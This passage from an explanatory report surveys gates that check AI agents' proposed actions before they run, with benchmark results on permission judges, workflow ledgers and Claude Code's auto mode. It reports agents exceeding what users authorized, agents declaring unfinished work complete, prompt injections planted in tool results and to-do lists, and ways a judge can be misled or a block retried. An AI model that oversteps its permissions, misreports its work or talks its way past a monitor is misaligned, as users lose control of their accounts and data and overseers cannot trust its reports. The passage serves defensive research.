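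AttriGuard should allow an email to Alice or Bob and block one to Carol, whom the user never mentioned. With the to-do list, a call prompted by an item that an attacker added would reappear in the rerun, because the user told the agent to follow the list. He and colleagues excluded such cases from their AgentDojo tests, along with attacks that need no tool and only change what the agent writes. These exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases, so the 0% attack rate covers neither kind. AttriGuard also made long tasks harder to complete. With Llama, completion of harmless travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, fell by roughly 20%, partly because legitimate calls didn't always reappear in the rerun. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a doubtful call instead of blocking it.

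Under PROVISO's stated principle, outside text may supply values but may not change the user's objective. The network learns from examples rather than following this rule directly, so its treatment of a to-do list would depend on its training. On AgentDojo, PROVISO couldn't complete a task if both available runs had failed.

Rewritten parameters and legitimate reuse of content also complicate matching an action's content to its source, according to *AGATE* (2026), a defense that tracks both authorization and the origin of data. For example, an agent might reformat an account number so that it no longer matches the invoice exactly, or copy a paragraph from an email because the user wants to forward it.

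For the to-do list, the gate would need information about who wrote each item and whether the user meant to give that person control. He and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the agent can't provide this. A company could restrict who may edit the file, or have the agent show the user the list before starting work.

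## Benchmark experiments: models that judge a proposed action

Some facts a gate needs are stated only in ordinary language. Suppose a shop refunds goods "damaged in transit", and a customer writes, "The box was soaked and the lamp won't turn on. Can you sort it out?" A fixed rule can't determine whether a soaked box counts as damage in transit, or whether the customer wants a refund or a new lamp. A judge model can read the message and the policy and give an answer, though it may be wrong. Claude Code and Codex use models to review some actions, and Google has described its own judge. But the most detailed error counts come from benchmarks where researchers know the right answer.

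### JevAct: code, questions and a threshold

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that divides each check between a program and a judge model. It checks two kinds of proposal. A write call changes a record or a setting. A hand-off ends the agent's attempt, either by transferring the customer to a person or by telling them that nothing more can be done. Each step has four stages:

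1. Propose: the agent's model writes a message, which may contain tool calls.
2. Trigger: a write call or a hand-off starts the matching check, and any other message goes through.
3. Check: the gate passes the proposal or flags it, with a text that names the problem.
4. Commit or revise: a passed proposal runs. JevAct discards a flagged one, and the agent reads the feedback and proposes again.

Before the agent starts work, Claude Opus 4.6 compiles the company's policy. For each write tool, it produces yes/no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and a Python function that computes what the records can settle. For a simulated airline with six write tools, it wrote 86 questions. Cancelling a reservation involves conditions like these:

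| Condition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The customer booked within the last 24 hours | Code, from the booking record |
| The ticket is in business class | Code, from the booking record |
| The insurance covers the customer's reason | The judge, from the policy and the conversation |
| The customer asked to cancel and wasn't just asking about it | The judge, from the conversation |
| The agent listed the details and the customer said yes | The judge, from the conversation |

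The judge is Kev-27B, an open model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less. If Kev gives a probability of 0.03 that the customer confirmed the cancellation, JevAct flags the call. If the probability is 0.10, JevAct treats the cancellation as confirmed, although by Kev's estimate it probably was not.

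A lenient threshold makes sense when a call must meet many conditions, because false alarms add up across questions just as they do across an agent's steps. JevAct also drops any question for which Kev confidently finds a violation in more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. This filter removed 17 of the 86 airline questions, but it would also remove a good question about a rule that agents often break.

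JevAct allows the agent two revisions for a write call and one for a hand-off. If the agent proposes a forbidden cancellation and repeats it after being flagged, JevAct flags it again and instructs the agent to answer the customer instead. If the agent proposes the cancellation a third time, JevAct executes it without a check. This limit keeps the gate from blocking an agent forever, but it means JevAct can make mistakes rarer but can't guarantee to prevent them. A gate that has to stop a payment would need to refuse or escalate the third proposal. The generated code isn't fail-closed either, because JevAct treats a crash in it as "no violation found".

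### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers ran the same agents with and without JevAct, three times per task. Two of the three benchmarks, Airline and Telecom, belong to τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The third, BFCL, tests sequences of tool calls and has no written policy, so JevAct used two generic checks on it. The table shows results for some of the agents.

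| Benchmark and agent | Solved in all three runs, without → with JevAct | Solved in at least one run, without → with JevAct |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% → 80.7% | 72.8% → 100% |
| Telecom, Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% → 82.5% | 99.1% → 100% |
| Telecom, GPT-4.1 | 11.4% → 17.5% | 45.6% → 83.3% |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 36.0% → 46.0% | 66.0% → 82.0% |
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0% → 66.0% | 86.0% → 90.0% |
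| BFCL, GPT-4.1 | 38.2% → 47.8% | 54.0% → 60.2% |
| BFCL, gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% → 47.6% | 57.8% → 54.2% |

On Telecom, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On Airline, that share rose for four of six agents and fell for two. Airline has only 50 tasks, so a single task moves a score by two points. On BFCL, consistency rose by 0.1 to 9.6 points for all nine agents, but the number of tasks solved in at least one run fell for five. JevAct helped those five succeed more regularly at tasks they could already do, but did not widen the range of tasks they could solve.

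The Telecom agents troubleshoot customers' phones, and their main failure is giving up too early. To catch this, the hand-off check uses a list of repair steps and flags a proposed hand-off if a required step is still open. One version of the list mistakenly counted the step "enable roaming" as settled if the customer wasn't traveling, so the step looked settled even when nobody had asked whether the customer was traveling. The researchers had to instruct the compiler not to treat a condition as ruled out when nobody has discussed it.

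They switched the hand-off check off for Airline because in offline tests it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in episodes the agent had otherwise solved. The check is also imprecise on Telecom. In a replay of 609 Telecom hand-offs, it named 319 of 533 repairs that were still necessary, but also 193 of 245 repairs that the task didn't require. An unnecessary repair step may take a phone customer only a few minutes, so a check with many false alarms can still be useful there.

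The Telecom gain may not extend far, for two reasons. The researchers used logs from 74 of the 114 tasks to decide which checklist steps to drop, and revised the checklist after reviewing results. The gain also disappeared when gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. The rate of success in all three runs then changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

### How much the judge contributes

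A gate with feedback can help because its verdicts are correct, or just because it makes the agent reconsider. The researchers tried to separate these effects on Airline, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task.

| Gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every write call flagged once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

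Code alone produced most of the gain. Thinking again helped gpt-oss-120b but not GPT-4.1. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, flagging every write call raised the rate of success in all three runs from 32% to 42%. The full gate and random flags worked equally well.

The judge's error rates explain why it added so little. On 260 labeled write calls, Kev flagged 32 of the 101 wrong ones and 2 of the 159 correct ones, a miss rate of 68% and a false-block rate of 1.3%. A better judge answering the same questions would still miss many wrong calls, because 42 of the 101 fail none of the compiled questions. The questions encode the airline's policy, and a call can follow the policy without being what the customer asked for.

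### The same operation with and without permission

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether judges respond to authorization at all. Each scenario keeps the operation fixed, including details such as the amount and the recipient, and changes only the evidence about permission. A refund scenario could look like this:

| Evidence given to the judge | Correct verdict |
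|---|---|
| The manager has delegated refunds of this size, and the delegation is active | Allow |
| A colleague with that authority has handed the case over, and the new owner has accepted it | Allow |
| The manager has revoked the delegation | Refuse |
| The delegation covers only smaller refunds | Refuse |

The test set has 40 scenarios, each in four contexts, for a total of 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. Three security specialists independently labeled these and 40 development cases, and all three agreed on 186 of the 200.

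A judge that uses only the operation must give the same verdict in all four contexts. If it allows a share *a* of the scenarios, its miss rate is *a* and its false-block rate is 1 − *a*, so the two always add up to 100%. The last column of the table gives this sum, which is 0% for a judge that uses the evidence perfectly.

| Judge | Forbidden operations allowed, of 80 | Lawful operations stopped, of 80 | Sum of error rates |
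|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 26% |
| NeMo Guardrails self-check | 14 | 8 | 28% |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 35% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 58 | 4 | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 90% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 47 | 34 | 101% |

PolicyGuard-4B gave no usable answer in 67 of the 160 cases, and Nemotron gave none in 12. The gate stops the operation whenever this happens.

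Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, as a control. A refund looks equally harmless before and after the manager revokes permission, so a model that checks for harmful content would not detect the violation. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a larger version of Qwen3Guard, which caught only 1.7% of unsafe calls in recorded AgentDojo runs.

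Their GPT-4o runs show the opposite error. The model caught all 352 unsafe calls but, judging by its reported accuracy, also flagged about 62% of the 868 harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that several judges flagged harmless calls merely because a planted instruction appeared earlier in the conversation. A judge that reacts to signs of danger can therefore allow an unauthorized action that looks routine and block an authorized one that follows suspicious text.

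Two judges made no errors on Jing and colleagues' 160 cases, so the researchers also tried a harder set of 1,215 requests from public examples for access-control software. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. The other judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, wrongly denied 174 of the 767 requests it should have approved. A company wouldn't need a judge for these requests, because policy engines answer them exactly and were the researchers' source for the correct answers. The results still show that a perfect score on one set of rules may not carry over to another. Neither test includes an agent working through several steps.

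A faulty judge can also look safe if the gate blocks an operation whenever the judge's answer is malformed. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its verdict, the gate stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them only because the answer was malformed. It let through just 10 of the 80 lawful operations. Forcing the model to write in a valid format raised that number to 71, and the gate still allowed no forbidden operations. In three later runs with the forced format and random variation in the model's answers, the gate allowed six, zero and three forbidden operations.

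### Earlier judges that write or follow rules

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combined code and judgment before JevAct did. A model wrote a short program to check each proposed action, and the program's result was the verdict. On 200 web tasks with rules such as "no car rental without a driver's license", GPT-4 was right in 90.0% of cases this way, compared with 82.5% when it judged the action directly. On 316 requests for hospital records, it was right in 98.7% of cases with the program and 97.5% without it. In one hospital case, a model judging directly let a nurse see diagnoses because it had mistakenly added the diagnosis database to the list that nurses may use.

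Putting the rules in the agent's own instructions worked worst. With this method, the hospital agent running on GPT-4 answered only 3.2% of permitted requests correctly. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) retested GuardAgent on recorded runs of web agents, some of which attackers had manipulated. The table averages the results for two types of attack.

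| Judge | Accuracy | False-block rate | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole policy | 75% | 7.1% | 6–7 s |
| GPT-4o, asked about each rule in turn | 82% | 16.6% | 75–80 s |
| GuardAgent | 83% | 12.5% | 59–62 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 4.8% | 31–34 s |

Asking GPT-4o about each rule and flagging the run after any "violated" answer more than doubled the false-block rate. ShieldAgent avoids much of this by learning a weight for each rule from examples. It computes how well the situation fits the weighted rules with the proposed action and without it, and allows the action if

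P(with the action) − P(without the action) ≥ ε

where the operator chooses the margin ε. An action can therefore break a rule with a low weight and still pass. That helps when the compiler has misread a rule, but a company couldn't use it for a limit that must never give way.

Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent return its objections to a working agent. The share of the agent's completed GitLab tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

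### Refusing with a reason

A gate that flags a call can either end the task or explain the problem and let the agent continue. Mou and colleagues compared these two responses using their own judge, TS-Guard, which reports whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and how safe the call is. The table shows the results on AgentDojo under attack.

| Agent and response to a flagged call | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
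|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no gate | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, end the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o, return feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no gate | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, end the task | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, return feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Feedback was almost as safe as ending the task, and it let the agents finish more of their work. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback, because the system that ended tasks also filtered the agent's input.

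The content of the feedback also affected how often attacks succeeded. In another benchmark with planted instructions, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 86.5% of cases without a gate, 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it received TS-Guard's full explanation. A rating alone doesn't identify which instruction to ignore, so the agent may propose a variation of the same call.

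This method depends on the agent using the explanation, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't. If an agent keeps pursuing a planted goal, each explanation also gives it a hint about how to get past the judge. Feedback is safest when the gate checks every revised proposal, however many there are. JevAct lacks this protection because it limits the number of revisions.

### Whether a judge shares the agent's blind spots

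Agents and judges are often similar models with similar training, so a judge may misread a policy in the same way the agent did. The judge's miss rate on errors planted by researchers could therefore be lower than its miss rate on an agent's real errors, which a similar model has already failed to catch.

The same problem limits how much a second judge can help. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of unacceptable actions. If their errors are independent, only 4% of those actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, 20% still get past both, and the second judge adds only its own false blocks.

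Some evidence supports the objection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges of customer-transaction agents, cites a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer errors in model answers than people did. In that study, comparing repeated answers from the same model brought no improvement, so asking the same model repeatedly may not help.

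Direct tests on proposed actions gave less clear results. *Think Before You Act* tested its write gate on Airline with several judges, including two models that judged their own proposals. The table gives the average share of successful runs.

| Judge | GPT-4.1 as agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 65.3% |
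| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0% | 64.7% |

Self-review raised success by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 10 for Haiku. GPT-4.1 did somewhat better with other judges, but the largest difference, 4.7 points, was only 7 of 150 runs. Haiku did about equally well with every judge. But the code checks ran in every case and may have caught errors that a model would have missed in its own work.

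One case in Jing and colleagues' access-control test is weak evidence that models from the same developer make the same errors. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly let a user named Bob view a root folder because he owned a document inside it. Adding the smaller Qwen3.5-9B as a second reviewer didn't correct this error, while adding gpt-oss-safeguard, from a different developer, did. But Qwen3.5-9B wrongly approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, so it would probably have missed this one even if its errors were unrelated to the larger model's. With gpt-oss-safeguard as the second reviewer, the gate also lost 171 lawful approvals while preventing only one wrong one.

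Using models from different developers doesn't ensure different errors either. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studied models that judge finished conversations rather than proposed actions. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient toward failures by a Claude agent, while GPT-6 Sol was more lenient toward failures by GPT-4o. GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harder on GPT-4o. Because the study included only two agents, it can't separate the effect of a judge and agent belonging to the same model family from the effect of differences in ability. Combining four judges canceled some of their errors, but they split two against two on 27% of the conversations, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers counted ties.

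Before choosing a judge, a company can measure this overlap by collecting wrong actions its own agent has proposed and counting how many each candidate misses. Code that reads a balance from a record avoids both models' misreadings of the conversation, but it can still implement the policy incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled JevAct's checks and was also one of the agents tested, so if it misunderstood the airline's rules, the same error could have affected both the proposed action and the check.

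## Prototypes: gates on workflow stages and recommendations

A gate can check a proposed refund by looking up the balance. A proposal such as "this stage is complete" or "rely on this conclusion" is harder to check because it is a claim about the agent's own work. JevAct's hand-off check dealt with one such claim, that no repair steps were left to try. These claims matter when someone acts on them, for example when an insurer treats a file as reviewed and issues the policy. The gate therefore needs a list of what the stage requires and evidence for each item other than the agent's own statement that it has finished.

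### The obligation ledger

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such statements can be trusted, using SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents produce files such as a web page with a chart. Across seven models, the share of runs that agents declared complete was 29 to 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Their gate, SpecHarness, keeps a ledger of obligations that the agent can't write to. It works as follows:

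1. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts requirements from the task, the workspace and any accompanying instructions.
2. A requirement becomes a mandatory obligation only if a fixed program, the validator, can test it reliably. Vague or subjective requirements remain advice.
3. The agent proposes actions, repairs or completion.
4. After an action, trusted software inspects the resulting files, and the validator returns "passed", "failed" or "error".
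5. SpecHarness records a pass or failure in the ledger, along with the versions of everything the test relied on.
6. It accepts completion only if every mandatory obligation has a passing entry that is still current.

Evidence is admissible if it comes from the observer and validator assigned to that obligation, concerns the right object and version, and gives a clear pass or failure. A tool's own report of success is not admissible. A validator error leaves the obligation open, so the gate fails closed in that case.

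In one task, an agent has to build a chart page that works offline. SpecHarness records a pass once the validator finds the required files and a local copy of the charting library. If the agent then edits the page, the pass no longer counts because it applies to an old version. Li and colleagues tested this rule with 248 deliberate changes to files, settings and other dependencies. SpecHarness discarded the outdated evidence every time, but always accepted it when the version check was turned off.

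| Average over seven models | Agent alone | With SpecHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed the hidden tests | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| Extracted requirements not met | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| Runs accepted as complete although the result failed | 32.8% | 12.8% |

The gate was less strict than the last row suggests. With SpecHarness, 164 of 609 runs failed the hidden tests, and judging from the reported percentages, the gate accepted about 78 of them. It therefore missed nearly half of the bad results that reached it, although the agents had probably fixed the easier failures by then.

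The comparison also doesn't show how much the ledger contributed, because agents with SpecHarness received feedback and chances to repair their work, and used about 53% more tokens. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Li and colleagues removed only the ledger's control over acceptance. They report that 81.6% of those runs passed and that the system accepted another 25.3% that had failed. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong or follow a different definition from the paper's.

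SpecHarness could check only 110 of its 250 mandatory obligations (44%) before an action ran. For the other 140, the agent wrote its files in an isolated workspace, and the gate inspected them before accepting the work. Checking afterward is good enough for a chart, which nobody uses until the gate accepts it, but not for an email, which can't be recalled once it is sent.

### Hold or reject

A gate may refuse to pass a stage because it knows of a violation or because it lacks a fact. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, keep these cases apart in a framework for agents that design and simulate machine parts. Let V be the set of confirmed violations and U the set of required facts that are still unknown. The verdict is then:

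- **Reject** if V contains anything.
- **Hold** if V is empty but U is not.
- **Accept** if both are empty and the gate has established that it ran every required check.

The last condition matters because both sets are also empty when the gate has checked nothing.

Suppose an agent designs a cooling plate for a battery that must stay at or below 40 °C. If the simulation at low coolant flow is missing, the gate holds the design, which can proceed unchanged once a good result arrives. If the simulation gives 75 °C, the gate rejects the design, and more documentation won't change that because the evidence is complete and the design has failed. A workflow that records only "simulation stage complete" would not capture this difference.

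The table shows how a simulation job moves through the framework's states. The times and results come from a real run, for which Wang and colleagues deliberately issued a permit that was too short.

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Created | The agent submits the job |
| Context frozen | The gate records the versions of the design, the rules and the official baseline |
| Plan evaluated | The gate checks that the plan covers both temperature and pressure |
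| Action admitted | The gate issues a permit valid for 60 seconds |
| Executing | The simulation takes about 91 seconds, so the permit expires |
| Effect observed | The gate isolates the finished result |
| Evidence evaluated | The results, 29.0 °C and 17.6 kPa, are within the limits of 40 °C and 45 kPa |
| Activation candidate | The gate compares the current design, baseline and rules with the recorded ones |
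| Committed | If nothing has changed, the result enters the official records |

If something has changed, the job goes to "rebase required", and the agent must adapt its work to the current version. A missing fact or a violation can also send the job to "held" or "rejected" along the way. The expired permit only prevents anyone from using the simulation's result before a new check. The simulation itself keeps running, because stopping it could destroy useful work.

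Holding for missing facts can delay a lot of good work. Wang and colleagues simulated a gate that needs four observations, each of which may be temporarily unavailable. If each is missing with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a hold is

1 − (1 − q)⁴

At q = 20% this is 59%, and in 200 simulated runs the gate held back 55.5% of acceptable proposals. All of those proposals went through when the data returned. When the researchers made the gate treat missing facts as passes, it let hazardous proposals through in 48 of 200 runs.

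A gate may also never receive a fact that the system has recorded. In another test, agents designed mounting brackets with real design software. For 18 brackets that entered the official records, the software had recorded that the design did not preserve the mounting interface, but the program connecting the software to the gate reported "match". One bracket had the center of a hole at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long. A later audit script passed 17 of the 18, partly because it misread the hole positions. After the researchers repaired the connection, the gate failed all 18 in a replay and passed one sound bracket.

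### A rule that changes halfway

Workflows with several stages raise the question of how much old evidence survives a change. Salas tested this with a prototype called Matrix that takes on new vendors for a company. It applies the reject-and-rerun principle to the branches of a workflow:

| Branch | Under the first tax rule | After the tax rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Verified | Earlier evidence still counts |
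| Security review | Verified | Earlier evidence still counts |
| Tax documents | Verified | Evidence lapses, and the agent repeats the work under the new rule |
| Vendor activation | Waits for the other three | Waits until the new tax evidence arrives |

Matrix can limit the rerun to one branch because each piece of evidence is linked to the rules and facts behind it. In a simpler version of the workflow, Salas also left a required fact out of the agent's first proposal. Matrix reported the missing item and issued no tasks until the agent supplied it. When the corrected proposal was still incomplete, Matrix escalated the case without running anything.

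All 60 checks in the full workflow succeeded, but these were 20 checks on each of three synthetic runs. Salas wrote the workflow, the rule change and the checks, and used a small model, Phi-4, with three random seeds (starting values for the model's random choices). A comparison system without Matrix's selective reruns reached the same final outcome but used eight attempts per run instead of six. Matrix's advantage was therefore less repeated work and a record of which evidence supported the approval.

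Like Salas's central service, Matrix relies on a complete list of links, so it would keep an outdated security review if nobody had recorded that the tax rule affected the review.

### Acting on a tentative belief

An agent may base a decision on a note that another agent left in shared memory. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a note as a proposal that must itself pass a check before agents act on it. The belief in the note moves through five states: raw, tentative, validated, committed and action-safe. It can also be quarantined, replaced or revoked.

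In their example, a support agent looks up order 841 and notes that it is eligible for a refund. The note is tentative, so MemTX blocks the refund call. To commit the note, MemTX checks four things:

- The source is authoritative enough, or the agent is confident enough.
- The information is still valid.
- It doesn't lose out to a conflicting belief that is newer or has a better source.
- It doesn't depend on a belief that someone has withdrawn.

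If the note passes, the agent can propose the refund again. If someone later withdraws the belief, MemTX also disables the beliefs and summaries derived from it. MemTX can't recover the money, so it logs the refund as irreversible.

The gate's condition is weaker than the example suggests. It blocks irreversible calls while a new tentative note is pending, so an agent can also lift the block by discarding the note. A stronger version adds the requirement that memory contain at least one action-safe belief, but that belief may concern a different order. Neither version therefore establishes that this refund is based on a checked belief.

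Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without. MemTX succeeded more often than the other eight methods with four of the five models. With the fifth, GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6%, behind an extended version of an earlier system called Cordon, which scored 77.8%. MemTX succeeded on 88% to 93% of 56 harder cases with the four stronger models, but on only 52% with Qwen2.5-14B. In 24 simulated refund episodes, it was the only method that caused no wrong irreversible action with any model.

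The main runs used only the weaker gate. In separate runs with the stronger gate, success rates hardly changed when memory already held committed beliefs, but the gate sometimes blocked legitimate work when memory held none.

The commit check failed in two kinds of cases. When an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording the source, every method failed with every model. In other cases, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent submitted it again in a new transaction, where it no longer counted as late.

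### Does the recommendation follow the evidence?

An agent can make the right recommendation without having a good reason for it. If most insurance files are sound, a program that always recommends approval will usually agree with the experts, and its score won't show that it never reads the files.

*Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an agent that recommends how to interpret columns in two collections of brain-scan data. In one column, called "Dx", the codes 0 and 1 show whether a person has schizophrenia, but no document records which code means which. The agent may guess correctly, but researchers shouldn't rely on the guess. The agent therefore proposes both a label and an action, such as accepting the label or escalating the case.

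The study ran 230 decisions twice. In the second run, the agent also saw an earlier proposal that it had to check.

| Model | Correct label | Correct action | Unsupported commitments proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 85.7% → 87.0% | 40.9% → 83.0% | 37.8% → 19.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.0% → 72.6% | 26.5% → 37.4% | 20.0% → 35.2% |

Gemma's share of correct actions doubled, though its label score barely changed. Qwen's labels improved, but it proposed more commitments that the evidence didn't support. Part of Gemma's gain comes from the design, because an agent can't correct a proposal it hasn't seen. "Correct" here means agreement with answers that the researchers derived from their own rules, without review by outside experts.

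Sabbaghziarani and colleagues test whether an answer depends on the evidence by changing one decisive fact and asking again. For a refund, the first file might record that the customer returned the lamp, and the second that the lamp never arrived, so the recommendation should change from "pay" to "don't pay". A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The test also needs control pairs in which an irrelevant fact changes and the answer should stay the same. Without them, a system that changes its answer whenever a fact changes could pass.

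To check the method, the researchers built a program that always repeats its first answer. It was right on every original case and scored zero on the pairs. Their own rule-based gate got 55 of 58 pairs right, and in the other three its first answer was already wrong. They didn't give this test to the two language models, so the result shows that the test can catch a program that never changes its answer, but it doesn't show whether Gemma or Qwen would pass. Jing and colleagues did test language models as judges, using permission scenarios that vary the evidence in a similar way, and some failed badly.

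A gate that requires evidence can block an agent even when the agent is right. With Gemma, the gate blocked the diagnosis column in one collection, as its rule required, because the column's meaning was unresolved. This made all 157 people's records unusable, although the blocked interpretation matched the diagnosis already in use for every one of them. A person would have had to settle the column's meaning before the data could be used.

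### From test cases to error rates

Wang and colleagues report that their gate let through none of 29 hazardous changes, and they stress that this measures agreement with their specification. Even if the 29 had been a random sample of real hazards, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Salas's test had three runs without a failure, which would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% even if the runs had been random. Both limits are too low, because the researchers chose the cases and knew which checks the gate contained.

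Two-thirds of MemTX's 90 cases contain a trap, probably a far higher share than in an ordinary business, so the proportion of stops that are mistakes wouldn't apply there either. Test cases also can't show how often a company forgets to list an obligation, because the people who write them know what each stage requires.

Estimating error rates in use would require a random sample of real stage changes and recommendations, including those the gate accepted. Reviewers who didn't know the gate's verdict would decide whether the evidence was sufficient and whether the list of obligations was complete. They would also have to follow held cases to the end, since a hold may prevent a mistake or merely delay correct work. Among these prototypes, SpecHarness's hidden tests come closest to such an independent review, and they exposed failures that its validators had missed.

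## Measurements of deployed coding agents

Programmers use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to edit files and run shell commands on their own computers. Both products now include a judge model that can approve or block actions in the user's place, and both companies have published figures on how these models performed in real work. These figures cover actions from the companies' own employees, and the companies decided which verdicts counted as mistakes.

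### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, a judge model makes many of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything that a narrow rule written by the user allows | Run without review |
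| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | Run without review |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to other folders | The judge decides |

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder because this saves time and because programmers can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.

The user's own rules could leave a larger gap. If a user has allowed every Python command, the agent can do almost anything through Python. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that allows "npm test". Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a command can match a narrow rule and still contain a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users can close most of this gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the judge.

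For an action that needs review, the judge works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.

The second stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can lift blocks but not add them. This reduces false blocks but may increase misses.

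The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose because an agent could talk the judge into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes tool results because web pages and files can contain prompt injections. If a planted instruction leads the agent to upload passwords, the judge can detect that the user never asked for the upload without reading the instruction.

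Anthropic also found that adding the prose and tool results made the judge worse at catching overreaching actions. With tool calls alone, the judge missed the fewest such actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Removing tool results leaves the judge with less information. If the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In Fernandez's notation, the judge receives the action a but only part of the state s. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing state. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic now tells the judge whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code and whether an upload would go to a public or private repository.

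A separate program scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but doesn't block anything. The judge also reviews any task the agent delegates to a helper agent, because the helper's own judge would otherwise mistake the agent's instructions for the user's.

### What happens after a block

When the judge blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it's running from a script with no user present, it stops instead.

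A false block therefore usually leads to one retry rather than a failed task. This matters in long sessions because the chance of a false block grows with the number of calls. If the judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable calls, independently, the chance of at least one false block in 200 acceptable calls is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, states that Claude Code denies an action if the judge gives no verdict, for example because a request to Anthropic's server times out.

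### The launch figures

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions. The table shows the results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Measure | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

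The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone later flagged it. In each case the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

The true rate could be higher for two other reasons. The set contains only overreach that somebody noticed, and subtle cases may escape both people and the judge. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, so it isn't an independent test.

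Some of the synthetic leaks uploaded sensitive data, and others hid passwords in web addresses. The judge's lower miss rate on these leaks is plausible, since sending secrets to an unknown address is suspicious whatever the user asked for. Overreaching actions are harder to detect because the same command may be fine for one user and forbidden for another.

### Consent that doesn't cover the action

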